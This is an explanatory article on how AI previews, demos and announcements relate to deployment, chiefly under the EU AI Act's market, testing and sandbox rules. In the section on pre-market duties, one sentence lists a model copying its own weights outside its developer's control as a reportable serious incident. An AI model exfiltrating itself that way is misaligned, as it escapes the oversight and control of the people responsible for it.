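# AI previews, demos and marketing: where they fall between development and deployment

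## The stages between building an AI system and releasing it

An AI preview is a version of an AI system that people outside the company can use before the company declares it finished. A demo is a live or recorded showing in which the company controls the system's inputs and outsiders cannot use it themselves. Announcement material accompanies both and consists of the blog posts, videos, advertisements and charts of test scores that a company uses to promote a system, sometimes before anyone outside can try it.

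Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use previews, demos and marketing between training a system and putting it on general sale. The duties in laws and company safety policies are mostly triggered by one event, such as "deployment", "release" or "placing on the market". So it matters whether a demo or preview counts as that event, which is often unclear.

### The usual lifecycle

Engineers and regulators commonly divide the life of an AI system into phases. The best-known list is in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It has seven phases: planning and design; collecting and processing data; building a model or adapting an existing one; testing; "make available for use/deploy"; operation and monitoring; and retirement. The OECD says that the European Union,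 the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system and its lifecycle in their rules and guidance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based its own version on a related OECD scheme. In NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising, testing continues throughout the lifecycle, including after launch. NIST's *Appendix A* lists the tasks in each phase. Deployment tasks include piloting the system, checking that it works with older systems, ensuring that it complies with regulation and evaluating user experience.

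The OECD and NIST schemes both assume a single point at which a system passes from its builders to its users. The OECD says the phases often repeat and need not run in order, so a system may pass that point again with every new version. But the OECD combines two acts in the phrase "make available for use/deploy", and NIST counts a pilot as part of deployment. Under a literal reading of either scheme, a preview for twenty partners is already a deployment, while a demo has no phase of its own. This is hardly a fault in the schemes, since neither body wrote its scheme to settle legal deadlines, but it causes difficulty when a statute or safety policy uses the word "deployment" to define when a duty applies.

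*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes the model, which is the trained program, from the system, which is the usable product built around it. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Deploying means making a system available for its intended use, inside or outside the developing company. Releasing means giving others access to the model, as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to it.

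The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), called deployment and release "easily confused". A company can deploy a chatbot without releasing the model inside it, and a laboratory can release a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, without offering any product. A preview in a chat app is a deployment and a preview through an API is a release, whether or not the company thinks the system is finished.

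The boundary between development and deployment is no clearer when a company uses a system only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. It reviews more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concludes that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some of the definitions explicitly include internal use.

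### The forms in between

Research on AI release describes the levels between closed and open in more detail than the lifecycle schemes do. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. OpenAI's GPT-2 is the standard example of a staged release. In 2019 the company released four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases.

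These levels measure how much of a system outsiders can access, but they don't cover its status. "API access", for example, can describe an experimental version or a finished product. The table below adds status and gives the usual pattern for each form, though individual companies depart from it.

| Form | Who has access | Which version | Purpose | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | Nobody outside the company | None; the text may describe a version that never ships | Publicity, scientific credit | None |
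| Recorded demo | Nobody outside; viewers see chosen outputs | Whatever version made the recording | Publicity | Company picks the inputs and the best takes |
| Live demo run by staff | Nobody outside; an audience watches | A version that staff prepared for the event | Publicity, sales | Company picks the inputs but cannot discard a failed attempt |
| Outside testing | A few expert evaluators | Pre-release version, sometimes with filters off | Finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Short fixed period, under contract |
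| Unnamed model on a comparison site | Any visitor | One of possibly several candidates | Votes and conversation data | Company can withdraw it and sees the results privately |
| Limited preview | Chosen partners or people from a waiting list | Near-final version | Early use, feedback, sometimes defence against the model's own risks | Company can revoke access and restrict uses |
| Public preview | Anyone eligible | Version that the company may still change | Wide use and feedback | Free or paid, with few promises of stability |
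| General availability | All eligible customers | Version that the company declares finished | Ordinary use and sale | Standard contract and support |

In the first three rows, outsiders can see something of the system but cannot use it. Solaiman places publicly announced but inaccessible systems, such as Google's image generator Imagen, in the fully closed level, because announcing a system does not change who can access it. She also points out that developers can cherry-pick what they show. Publishing only pictures of animals or of human silhouettes, for example, gives little insight into how an image generator depicts people. Sometimes developers show a score instead. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. OpenAI had not released the model at the time.

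Outside testers get deeper access than any customer, but only for a short time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the best current practice, in which evaluators may retrain the model on data they choose, change how it selects its words, and see the probability it assigned to each one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum of 20 business days for such work, and no leading company appears to have given evaluators more than that.

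By contrast, public comparison sites give shallow access to a great many people. On Arena, the best-known one, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and Arena uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard. Some are pre-release models under codenames, which Arena presents as early access to models "still in development". Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer may test several variants and withdraw any of them. It receives the results privately once a model has at least 1,000 votes. Arena also gives the developer the conversations, with personal data removed, to help it improve the model. Visitors are using a real system, but they cannot look up its safety documents because they don't know which model it is.

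In April 2025 Arena, which scores AI models using human votes, announced a change to its policies after Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena's current policy requires a developer that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release (Arena, 2026). The public must also be able to use that model within two weeks.

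Limited previews differ most in their terms. In April 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to the participants in Project Glasswing, a consortium for securing important code. Anthropic called it a "gated research preview" but priced it at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text). Microsoft's *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)* (2026), a catalogue entry for the same model, gives priority to defensive cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reported that in an October 2026 preview of three OpenAI models on Google's cloud service, approved businesses could use the models for development and internal testing but not in their own products.

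The developer does not always decide who gets early access to an AI system. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the main academic proposals on staged and controlled release as decisions a developer makes about its own interface. In June 2026, however, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to partners that the US government had approved. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, quoted a description of them as a "small group of trusted partners". About 20 partners had access to the most powerful version, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*.

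The word "preview" is a poor guide to whether a model has been released. Anthropic dropped it from the names of the next Mythos models, but notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that access to Mythos 5 and 5.1 stayed limited to a small set of vetted organisations. Google kept the word for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, yet outsiders treated that model as released. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which compares models on business cases, gives it a release date of December 2025 and uses it as one of three leading models, alongside two without the label. Arena's leaderboard rules disregard the label and require that the public can download the model, call it through an open API with published prices, or use it in a public service. A public preview can meet that requirement, but Mythos 5 would not.

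### What depends on the classification

A system card, or model card, reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a report of this kind as typically the final step before deployment. If a preview counts as deployment, the card is due before the first partner uses the model. Otherwise, partners or even the general public may use the model for weeks before a card is published. However, a card can't include outside testers' findings until those testers have used the model, so a rule against any outside access without a card would block the testing that such a card needs to report.

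Whether a preview counts as deployment can also affect when a developer tests a model and adds safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and protections its most capable models need, and when. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They describe the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company applies certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Several companies added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If a framework requires such measures "before deployment", a company that does not regard its preview as deployment could begin the preview without them.

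There is a reasonable case for asking less of a limited preview, because the developer can monitor a small group of known users and revoke their access. The limit on access is therefore itself a safeguard, but how much it protects depends on how well it holds. Solaiman notes that users can share credentials or screens with people the developer never approved.

Responsibility for false claims is the least settled of the three. If the system shown is offered as a product, a false statement about it misleads customers, which consumer law has long covered. If the company presents it as research, the people misled may be investors, journalists or officials, and other rules apply, or possibly none. Under the EU's AI Act, promotional material also helps to legally define the provider's intended purpose for the system. Where one company offers another's model in preview, as Google did with OpenAI's,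 a customer can hold both companies to their claims.

### Exposure and belief

The stages between building an AI system and releasing it involve two problems, exposure and belief. Exposure is contact between a system and the world. People may use it, rely on it or misuse it, and it may act on other people's computers. Belief is what people think the system can do and how safe they think it is, whether or not they have used it. Rules about safeguards deal with exposure, rules about false claims deal with belief, and a system card is relevant to both.

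An AI system's exposure depends more on who can use it in practice than on whether it is formally a preview or a release. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that making a component available has little effect until people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. For example, anyone may download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it at home takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost $200,000 or more, not including servers. By contrast, people with no technical training, including malicious ones, can use a model through a free chat app. A public preview in such an app can therefore create far more exposure than the full release of a model that few can afford to run.

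People can form false beliefs about an AI system without having access to it. A recorded demo may reach millions of viewers without exposing any of them to the system, so the main problem with demos is that they can give viewers the wrong idea. A live demo can also affect the outside world, for instance if a system on stage places a real order. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which good results on standard tests often overstate how useful a system is in real work, so even an honest and accurate chart can mislead readers.

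A preview raises both problems, because its users are exposed to the system while everyone else forms a view from the label, the announcement and the users' reports. Direct use corrects some false beliefs, but only about the preview version, which the company may change before general availability. The two problems can also occur separately. Visitors to Arena may cast a thousand votes on a codenamed model without forming any belief about a product they could name. That belief comes later, if the developer releases the model and a score appears beside it.

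## When a preview counts as being on the market under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a product-safety law, and most of its duties begin when a product reaches the European market. It has no category for previews, and the 68 terms defined in Article 3 do not include "preview", "beta" or "release" (European Commission, *Article 3*). A company that opens an unfinished chatbot to users in Paris therefore has to work out whether this counts as "placing on the market" or "putting into service", two terms that EU law already used for goods such as lifts and medical devices.

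Most previews probably count as being on the market. The label and price make no difference, and one European customer is enough. The doubtful cases are waiting lists, previews whose partners are all outside Europe, and models that a company uses only internally.

### The definitions phrase by phrase

Under Article 3(9), a company places an AI system or general-purpose AI model on the market when it makes it available in the EU for the first time. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the system or model for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer (the person or organisation that will use it) for first use or for the provider's own use in the EU. This last definition covers only AI systems, not general-purpose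 AI models.

The Act does not define "supply". The usual aid to interpreting it is the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). The Commission wrote it before the AI Act existed and mostly with physical goods in mind, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask companies to interpret "placing on the market" in line with it. Under the Blue Guide, supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two people or organisations to transfer ownership, possession or some other right over a product. A loan or a gift is enough, and no physical handover is needed. Access to a hosted model fits this reasonably well, since the user gains a right to use the model while the developer keeps the model itself.

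"Commercial activity" means providing goods in a business context. Under the Blue Guide, whether a supply qualifies depends on the circumstances, including how regular the supplies are, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional gifts from charities and hobbyists usually do not qualify, although a non-profit organisation can still act commercially. A company that gives away a beta to collect feedback and attract customers is clearly acting commercially. An academic group that puts a model online for a week has a stronger case that it is not. But if the group gave a system to a hospital, it might still be putting that system into service, because Article 3(11) does not require a commercial activity.

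Article 3(10) covers free supply, so it treats a free beta the same as a paid one. If the developer publishes the model's weights, limiting the preview to research can add duties. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model is among the most advanced. But the European Commission does not treat a licence as open if it limits users to research or non-commercial work, so a research-only preview would not qualify for the exemption.

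The table applies each phrase to three kinds of preview.

| Phrase in the Act | Free public beta | Limited preview | Waiting-list release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Met when users get access | Met when a partner gets access | Arguable when the list opens, met when the company admits someone |
| First making available | Opening day of the beta | The first partner in the EU | The first person in the EU whom the company admits |
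| On the Union market | Met if the company accepts EU users | Not met if partners and their products all stay outside the EU | Not met if the company admits nobody from the EU |
| Commercial activity | Met for a company, doubtful for a short academic trial | Met, even if the partners are working on a public benefit such as security | Met for a company |
| Paid or free | No difference | No difference | No difference |
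| Own use | Does not apply, since outsiders are the users | Does not apply | Does not apply to people on the list, though staff may already be using the system |

A waiting list is hard to classify because the company makes an offer before it supplies anything. In the Blue Guide, supply includes any offer that could lead to the actual supply of products that already exist, such as an invitation to purchase or an advertising campaign. A company with a finished model could therefore be making it available on the day it opens the list. An offer made before the product is finished does not count, so opening a list for a model still in training would not make it available.

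The Blue Guide's rules on online sales suggest a later date. When a customer in the EU buys directly from a seller abroad, authorities may inspect the product as soon as the seller aims an offer at EU customers. But the product counts as on the market only once the customer has a confirmed order for an existing item that is ready to ship. For a waiting list, the nearest equivalent is when the company admits someone. That seems the better reading, because nobody has a right to use the model before then.

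A pure announcement is easier to classify because it involves no supply. When OpenAI reported its 2025 mathematics results for an unreleased model, it did not offer anyone the right to use the model.

Under the same online rules, a website aims its offer at the EU if it uses EU languages, accepts payment from EU customers and delivers to them. Being accessible from the EU is not enough to put a product on the EU market. A preview would normally stay outside that market if it blocks European accounts, but not if it knowingly accepts them.

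A preview can also enter the EU through a partner's product. If a developer gives a model only to an American partner, and the partner sells software containing the model in Europe, the European Commission treats the model as on the EU market from the day the software enters that market. The developer counts as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU. Google's preview of three OpenAI models did not allow customers to put the models in their own products, and a term like that reduces the risk of a preview reaching the EU market this way. Such a term makes no difference if the customer is in Europe.

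Because only the first supply counts as placing a model on the market, a preview can set the date for everything that follows. Ordinary goods reach the market one unit at a time, so a kettle sold after the rules change must meet the new rules even if the same design was on sale before. A hosted AI model has no separate units. The European Commission treats it as one model from the start of its large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities, through every later change the provider makes. If the preview was the first supply, the model is already on the market when it becomes generally available. Only a new pre-training run would clearly give the developer a new model and a new starting date.

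A company can benefit from having its preview count as being on the market. Duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that opened a preview in July 2025 and declared general availability that October could claim the extra two years only by arguing that the preview had placed the model on the market.

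Treating all versions as one model also weakens the claim that a preview is too unfinished to be on the market. Under the Blue Guide, a product can be placed on the market only after its manufacture is finished, and a developer might argue that continued retraining is part of manufacturing the model. But developers keep changing their models after general availability, so by this argument some models would never reach the market. A narrower exception covers pre-production units that a manufacturer hands over for testing.

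### The Commission's list of routes to the market

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover general-purpose models, roughly those that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. The guidelines give nine examples of how such a model reaches the market. In six, the developer supplies the model itself, through a software library, an API, a public download site, a physical copy, a cloud service or a copy on the customer's own computers. In two more, people receive the model inside a product, either a chatbot on the web or an app from an app store. The ninth is use in an internal process that is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

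The guidelines do not mention betas, previews or waiting lists. In their first eight examples, a model counts as on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether or not its developer considers it finished. The Commission also treats a model as on the market once its developer has made it available to one "downstream actor" in the EU, such as a company that builds products on it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a price per token and a small group of partners, would meet this description as soon as one partner had access in the EU.

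A company could argue that silence does not settle whether a preview is on the market, since the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model would give the company little help, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping only "before they are placed on the market". To rely on that exclusion, the company would first have to show that its preview had not placed the model on the market.

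Codenamed models on comparison sites are harder to classify. When a developer enters one on Arena, it supplies the model to another company, and visitors use it through a web chat, which resembles one of the nine examples. The developer can argue that it is collecting votes and data on a candidate it may withdraw. If European visitors can use the model, that argument is probably the weaker one, because the test in Article 3(10) is whether the developer supplied the model for use in the course of business, which includes gathering feedback on a future product.

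When a preview runs on another company's platform, the developer keeps its duties. In the Commission's example, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider. A partner that builds the model into its own system may become the provider of that system, with a separate set of duties.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes the same caveat. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, so a company that treats its European preview as not on the market is relying on the court to disagree with the Commission.

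### Use inside the company and the research exclusions

Developers often use a model themselves before they preview it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. If internal use already triggers the Act, the Act applies before the preview, and the preview's label matters much less. Pistillo (2026) examines the arguments on both sides in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* and concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal use, but calls this an open question.

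The simplest argument that the Act covers internal use concerns AI systems. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for "own use" in the EU, and the definition of an AI system does not separate internal users from external ones. On this reading, a developer that gives its Dublin staff an internal coding assistant has put a system into service. Other parts of Article 2 support the same conclusion. The Act applies to deployers in the EU, and the developer's Dublin office is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. The Act also applies when a company runs a system abroad and people use the output in the EU, such as when an American laboratory sends an AI system's research results to European colleagues.

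Pistillo is less sure that internal use could amount to placing on the market. "Commercial activity" could include use in the supplier's own business, as a similar phrase does in an EU regulation on deforestation, and the Commission's ninth example is a kind of internal use. But this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The Blue Guide also has a general exception for goods that a manufacturer makes for its own use. That exception is open to question because, according to *The new blue* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, another example in the guide suggests that goods supplied to a manufacturer's own employees are on the market.

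The argument for models is different, because the Act applies to them only when someone places them on the market. Pistillo relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles. Under it, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. Staff can do little with a bare model that has no interface, tools or permissions, so most internal use would count as placing the model on the market. The opposite reading would also be strange, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

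The best objection to Pistillo's case is an exemption in the same recital, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only summarises internal meetings would therefore be exempt, even inside a working system. A model that writes the code for the company's chatbot might not be, depending on what "essential" means. Pistillo's case is therefore weaker for models than for systems, but it still covers some of the uses that worry researchers most, such as AI that helps to build its successors.

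The Act also has two exclusions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), exempts systems and models built specifically and used solely for scientific research and development. A "research preview" will rarely meet this test because the developer usually trains the model for many uses, lets partners apply it to their own work and hopes to sell it. Pistillo cites Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a public release is unlikely to have science as its sole purpose. Recital 25 confirms this narrow reading by keeping other systems that people may use for research under the Act.

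It is less clear which research counts as scientific. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research aims to develop a product and can take place in a pilot plant or at full scale. By analogy, deliberately training a flaw into a model to study that flaw would be scientific, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

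Pistillo accepts that the analogy is imperfect. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific and enormous, and EU data-protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A developer could use that broad definition to defend a model that only runs laboratory experiments, but it would be much harder to defend a model that customers can try in the same way.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model from the Act until the system or model reaches the market or goes into service. The exclusion covers the developer's work but not the resulting product. It can therefore cover whatever the developer does in its own laboratory before a preview opens, but it ends once the developer gives someone in the EU access in the course of business, even if the company describes the whole preview as a test. Testing outside the laboratory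 has separate rules and conditions. If Pistillo is right about own use, the exclusion may end even earlier, on the day staff begin to use the system for ordinary work.

### Duties that begin before the market date

Some duties for the largest models apply regardless of any preview. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" (the potential for serious harm on a large scale) if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Because developers plan their computing well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The Commission should therefore know about a frontier model long before the first partner tries it.

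Offering a model only as a limited preview does not exempt it from this classification. Providers may argue that a model over the threshold has no systemic risk, but the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. Restricting access to a few trusted partners is presumably such a safeguard, though it may still count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risks.

Providers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout each model's life, starting with the pre-training run. The Commission expects more thorough work before "key decisions", and opening a preview seems to be one. Providers must also report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, counts serious security breaches among these, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights outside the company's control.

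The date a model is placed on the market still determines when other duties apply. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before that date. Providers must also publish a summary of the training data for every model on the market and give documentation to companies that build on the model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, advises that models new to the market since August 2025 must comply "from day one". If a preview counts as placing the model on the market, a developer that waits until general availability to publish its training summary will have published it late.

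Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk throughout their lifecycle. Under the measures Pistillo quotes, signatories may go ahead with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Because this commitment also covers development and use, a signatory that finds the risks unacceptable cannot justify opening a preview by arguing that it is not a release.

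Signatories also prepare a Model Report, the Code's main safety document. It must describe the versions of the model that are or will be on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ. A company that relaxes its filters for trusted security partners would need to describe that version separately. The report also broadly describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, which for a preview could include changes planned before general availability.

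For the first year, the European Commission could not enforce any of these duties, and it promised to treat signatories of the Code that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the duties in full. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to add safeguards or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may reduce the fine for a company that has followed the Code. A developer can easily recall a hosted preview by switching it off, but a recall would achieve much less for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

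### How promotional material affects a system's legal class

The Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and for many of them the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown by the instructions for use, the technical documentation and any "promotional or sales materials and statements".

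Suppose a company offers a general chatbot as a free public preview. In its terms, the company calls the chatbot experimental and tells users not to rely on it for decisions about people. But the launch video shows a recruiter uploading 300 CVs and receiving a ranked shortlist, with the caption "Screen applicants in minutes".

The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and in the video the company itself presents screening as a use of the chatbot. Without the video, the chatbot would be a general tool, and a recruiter who ranked applicants with it would be ignoring the company's warning. That would probably be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as predictable use outside the intended purpose.

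The company would point to its terms, but Article 3(12) lists instructions, marketing and technical documents together without ranking them. There would have been little reason to include advertisements in the definition if one line in the terms could always override them. The video is probably stronger evidence than the warning, because it shows one specific use and the warning is general. A vaguer slogan, such as "helps busy HR teams", would be weaker evidence, since HR teams also write newsletters and holiday policies.

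Under EU product law, a manufacturer must finish its compliance checks by the time it places a product on the market. Once the high-risk requirements apply, a company that opened this preview without those checks would be in breach from the first day, even if it clearly labelled the chatbot as experimental. If the company published the video but let nobody try the chatbot, it would not yet have placed a high-risk system on the market, because it would have supplied nothing. When access opened, the video would still be evidence of the chatbot's intended purpose unless the company had withdrawn or corrected it.

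The Act is less clear about advertisements that appear after launch. A "substantial modification" includes an unplanned change to the purpose for which a system "has been assessed", but a general chatbot may never have had such an assessment. Article 3(12) bases a system's intended purpose only on information from the provider, so claims by outsiders, such as a customer's video about screening applicants with the chatbot, do not change it. However, a provider that reposts the video with approval has arguably made a statement of its own.

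Only systems have an intended purpose under Article 3(12), so a chart of a model's test scores cannot by itself make the model high-risk. The chart can still be used against the developer in a dispute over systemic risk. A developer whose model passes the 10^25 threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission expects the developer to support this argument with actual or forecast benchmark results and considers such scores when it decides, so the argument would be hard to make just after announcing record scores.

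## Exemptions for tests, prototypes and trade-fair displays

Even if a preview would count as being on the market, an exemption may cover it. EU law has several for showing or trying out products that don't yet meet the rules. The AI Act exempts some supervised tests. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, has exemptions for prototypes at trade fairs and for unfinished software.

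The Cyber Resilience Act lets a company open a public beta without anyone's permission, as long as it displays a sign and uses the beta only for testing. The AI Act's exemption, by contrast, requires an approved plan, a time limit and the consent of the people involved, conditions that few betas would meet.

### Real-world testing under the AI Act

The AI Act's exclusion for research and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Real-world testing means temporarily trying a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Such a test does not place the system on the market or put it into service,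 provided it fulfils "all the conditions" of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 covers tests inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which an authority supervises the development of a new system, and Article 60 covers tests anywhere else.

Only providers and prospective providers of high-risk systems can use Article 60. The maker of the CV-ranking chatbot from the previous section, for example, might want five employers to try it on real vacancies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, another law firm's copy of the text, sets out what the company would have to do.

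The company would first write a testing plan covering the aims, methods, place, duration and population of the test, and submit it to the market surveillance authority in the country concerned. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The company would also register the test in an EU database and sign an agreement with the employers on who is responsible for what. If it had no establishment in the EU, it would need a legal representative there.

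The test could last six months at most, though the company could extend it by another six if it notified the authority beforehand and explained why. Qualified people at the company and the employers would have to oversee the system throughout the test, and they would have to be able to reverse or disregard its recommendations. Inspectors could arrive unannounced. The company would have to report any serious incident and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. It would also remain liable for any damage. Practices prohibited by Article 5 remain unlawful even in a test.

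Consent is probably the hardest condition for this company to meet. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, people must agree before they take part, after learning the purpose of the test, how long they will be involved, how to have the system's decisions reversed and whom to contact. The consent must be dated and documented, and each person must receive a copy. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can ask the company to delete their data. The Act defines these "subjects" only as those who participate in the test. For a CV tool, they presumably include job applicants, since they are the ones who would want a decision reversed. An employer with 300 applications would then need up to 300 consents and a way to handle applicants who refuse.

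Law enforcement has a narrow exception where asking for consent might make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the people involved, and the company must delete their personal data afterwards.

### Why an open beta rarely qualifies

Most public betas fail the first condition. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system, so its maker cannot use Article 60. Article 3(57) also refers to AI systems and not to general-purpose models, so a developer that offers a bare model through an API has no equivalent exemption for the model. Excluding systems that are not high-risk makes some sense, because they have fewer duties to be exempted from. That reasoning does not extend to the most capable models, which have substantial duties.

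A beta of a high-risk system would face other difficulties. Its maker usually wants users, publicity and general feedback, whereas the Act requires a test that helps to check conformity. The plan must define the population and the period, but an open beta admits anyone and often has no end date. Consent is easier to obtain when the user is the only person affected, because a sign-up form could give the required information, record the date and email a copy. Obtaining consent becomes very difficult when users enter data about other people, as recruiters, teachers and landlords would.

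The condition on reversal also excludes more than it first seems to. An employer can ignore a ranked shortlist, but once it has hired someone else, it can't easily reconsider an applicant whom the system placed 290th. A careful company might therefore run an experiment instead of a beta launch, in which employers also rank every application by hand and the two lists are compared before anyone is rejected.

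The definition requires all the conditions, so a company that misses one loses the exemption. If the company has given outsiders access in the course of business, the system is probably on the market. Applying for approval later cannot fix the mistake, because Article 60 allows testing only before a system reaches the market.

A limited preview with a few partners has a much better chance of qualifying, because the company knows who they are, can sign agreements with them and can supervise the trial. The company would still need to prepare the preview as a regulated study, and start at least a month before opening if the authority is slow to reply.

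### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, widened Article 60 of the AI Act. The article had covered only the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. It now also covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including toys, lifts and medical devices, although other laws on testing those products still apply.

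A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow tests for a further group of products, including machinery, cars and aircraft. A country that wants to allow them must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission before using it. The framework must include most of the conditions in Article 60. It need not require that people can reverse the system's decisions, probably because a decision such as braking a car can't be reversed in practice.

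Article 3(57) still mentions only Articles 57 and 60, so on a literal reading a test under Article 60a lacks the guarantee that it does not count as placing on the market. The omission may matter little, because most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these products.

The Omnibus also created an odd incentive to launch high-risk systems without first testing them under Article 60. That article became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. But the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a company that launches its CV tool does not have to meet those requirements, while a company that tests the same tool under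 Article 60 must write a plan, wait for approval and collect consents.

Launching early can bring a lasting advantage. Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a company that lawfully places one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the requirements apply can continue to supply that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A public beta that opened in 2027 could start this grace period, but an Article 60 test could not, because by definition it places nothing on the market. Most betas could easily lose the advantage, since their purpose is usually to find out what to change. A company that expects few changes still has a reason to run its trial as a market launch.

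### Sandboxes

A system that is not high-risk can have a recognised real-world test only through a sandbox. Every member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. The Commission adopted detailed rules in November 2026, and Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reproduces the reasoning behind them. Authorities select the participants, partly by how new the system is and how much a regulator could learn from it. Small companies normally take part free of charge, and others may have to pay the cost of the service. Each project follows a plan agreed with the authority and lasts for a limited time.

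A system that has gone through a sandbox is not presumed to comply with the Act, but the bodies that later assess it should take the sandbox's reports into account and work faster where they reasonably can.

*Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026), an academic analysis written before the Omnibus, found inconsistencies in how the Act deals with sandboxes and real-world testing and called on the Commission to clarify them. The Omnibus settled one practical matter by making the testing plan part of the sandbox plan when a sandbox project includes a real-world test.

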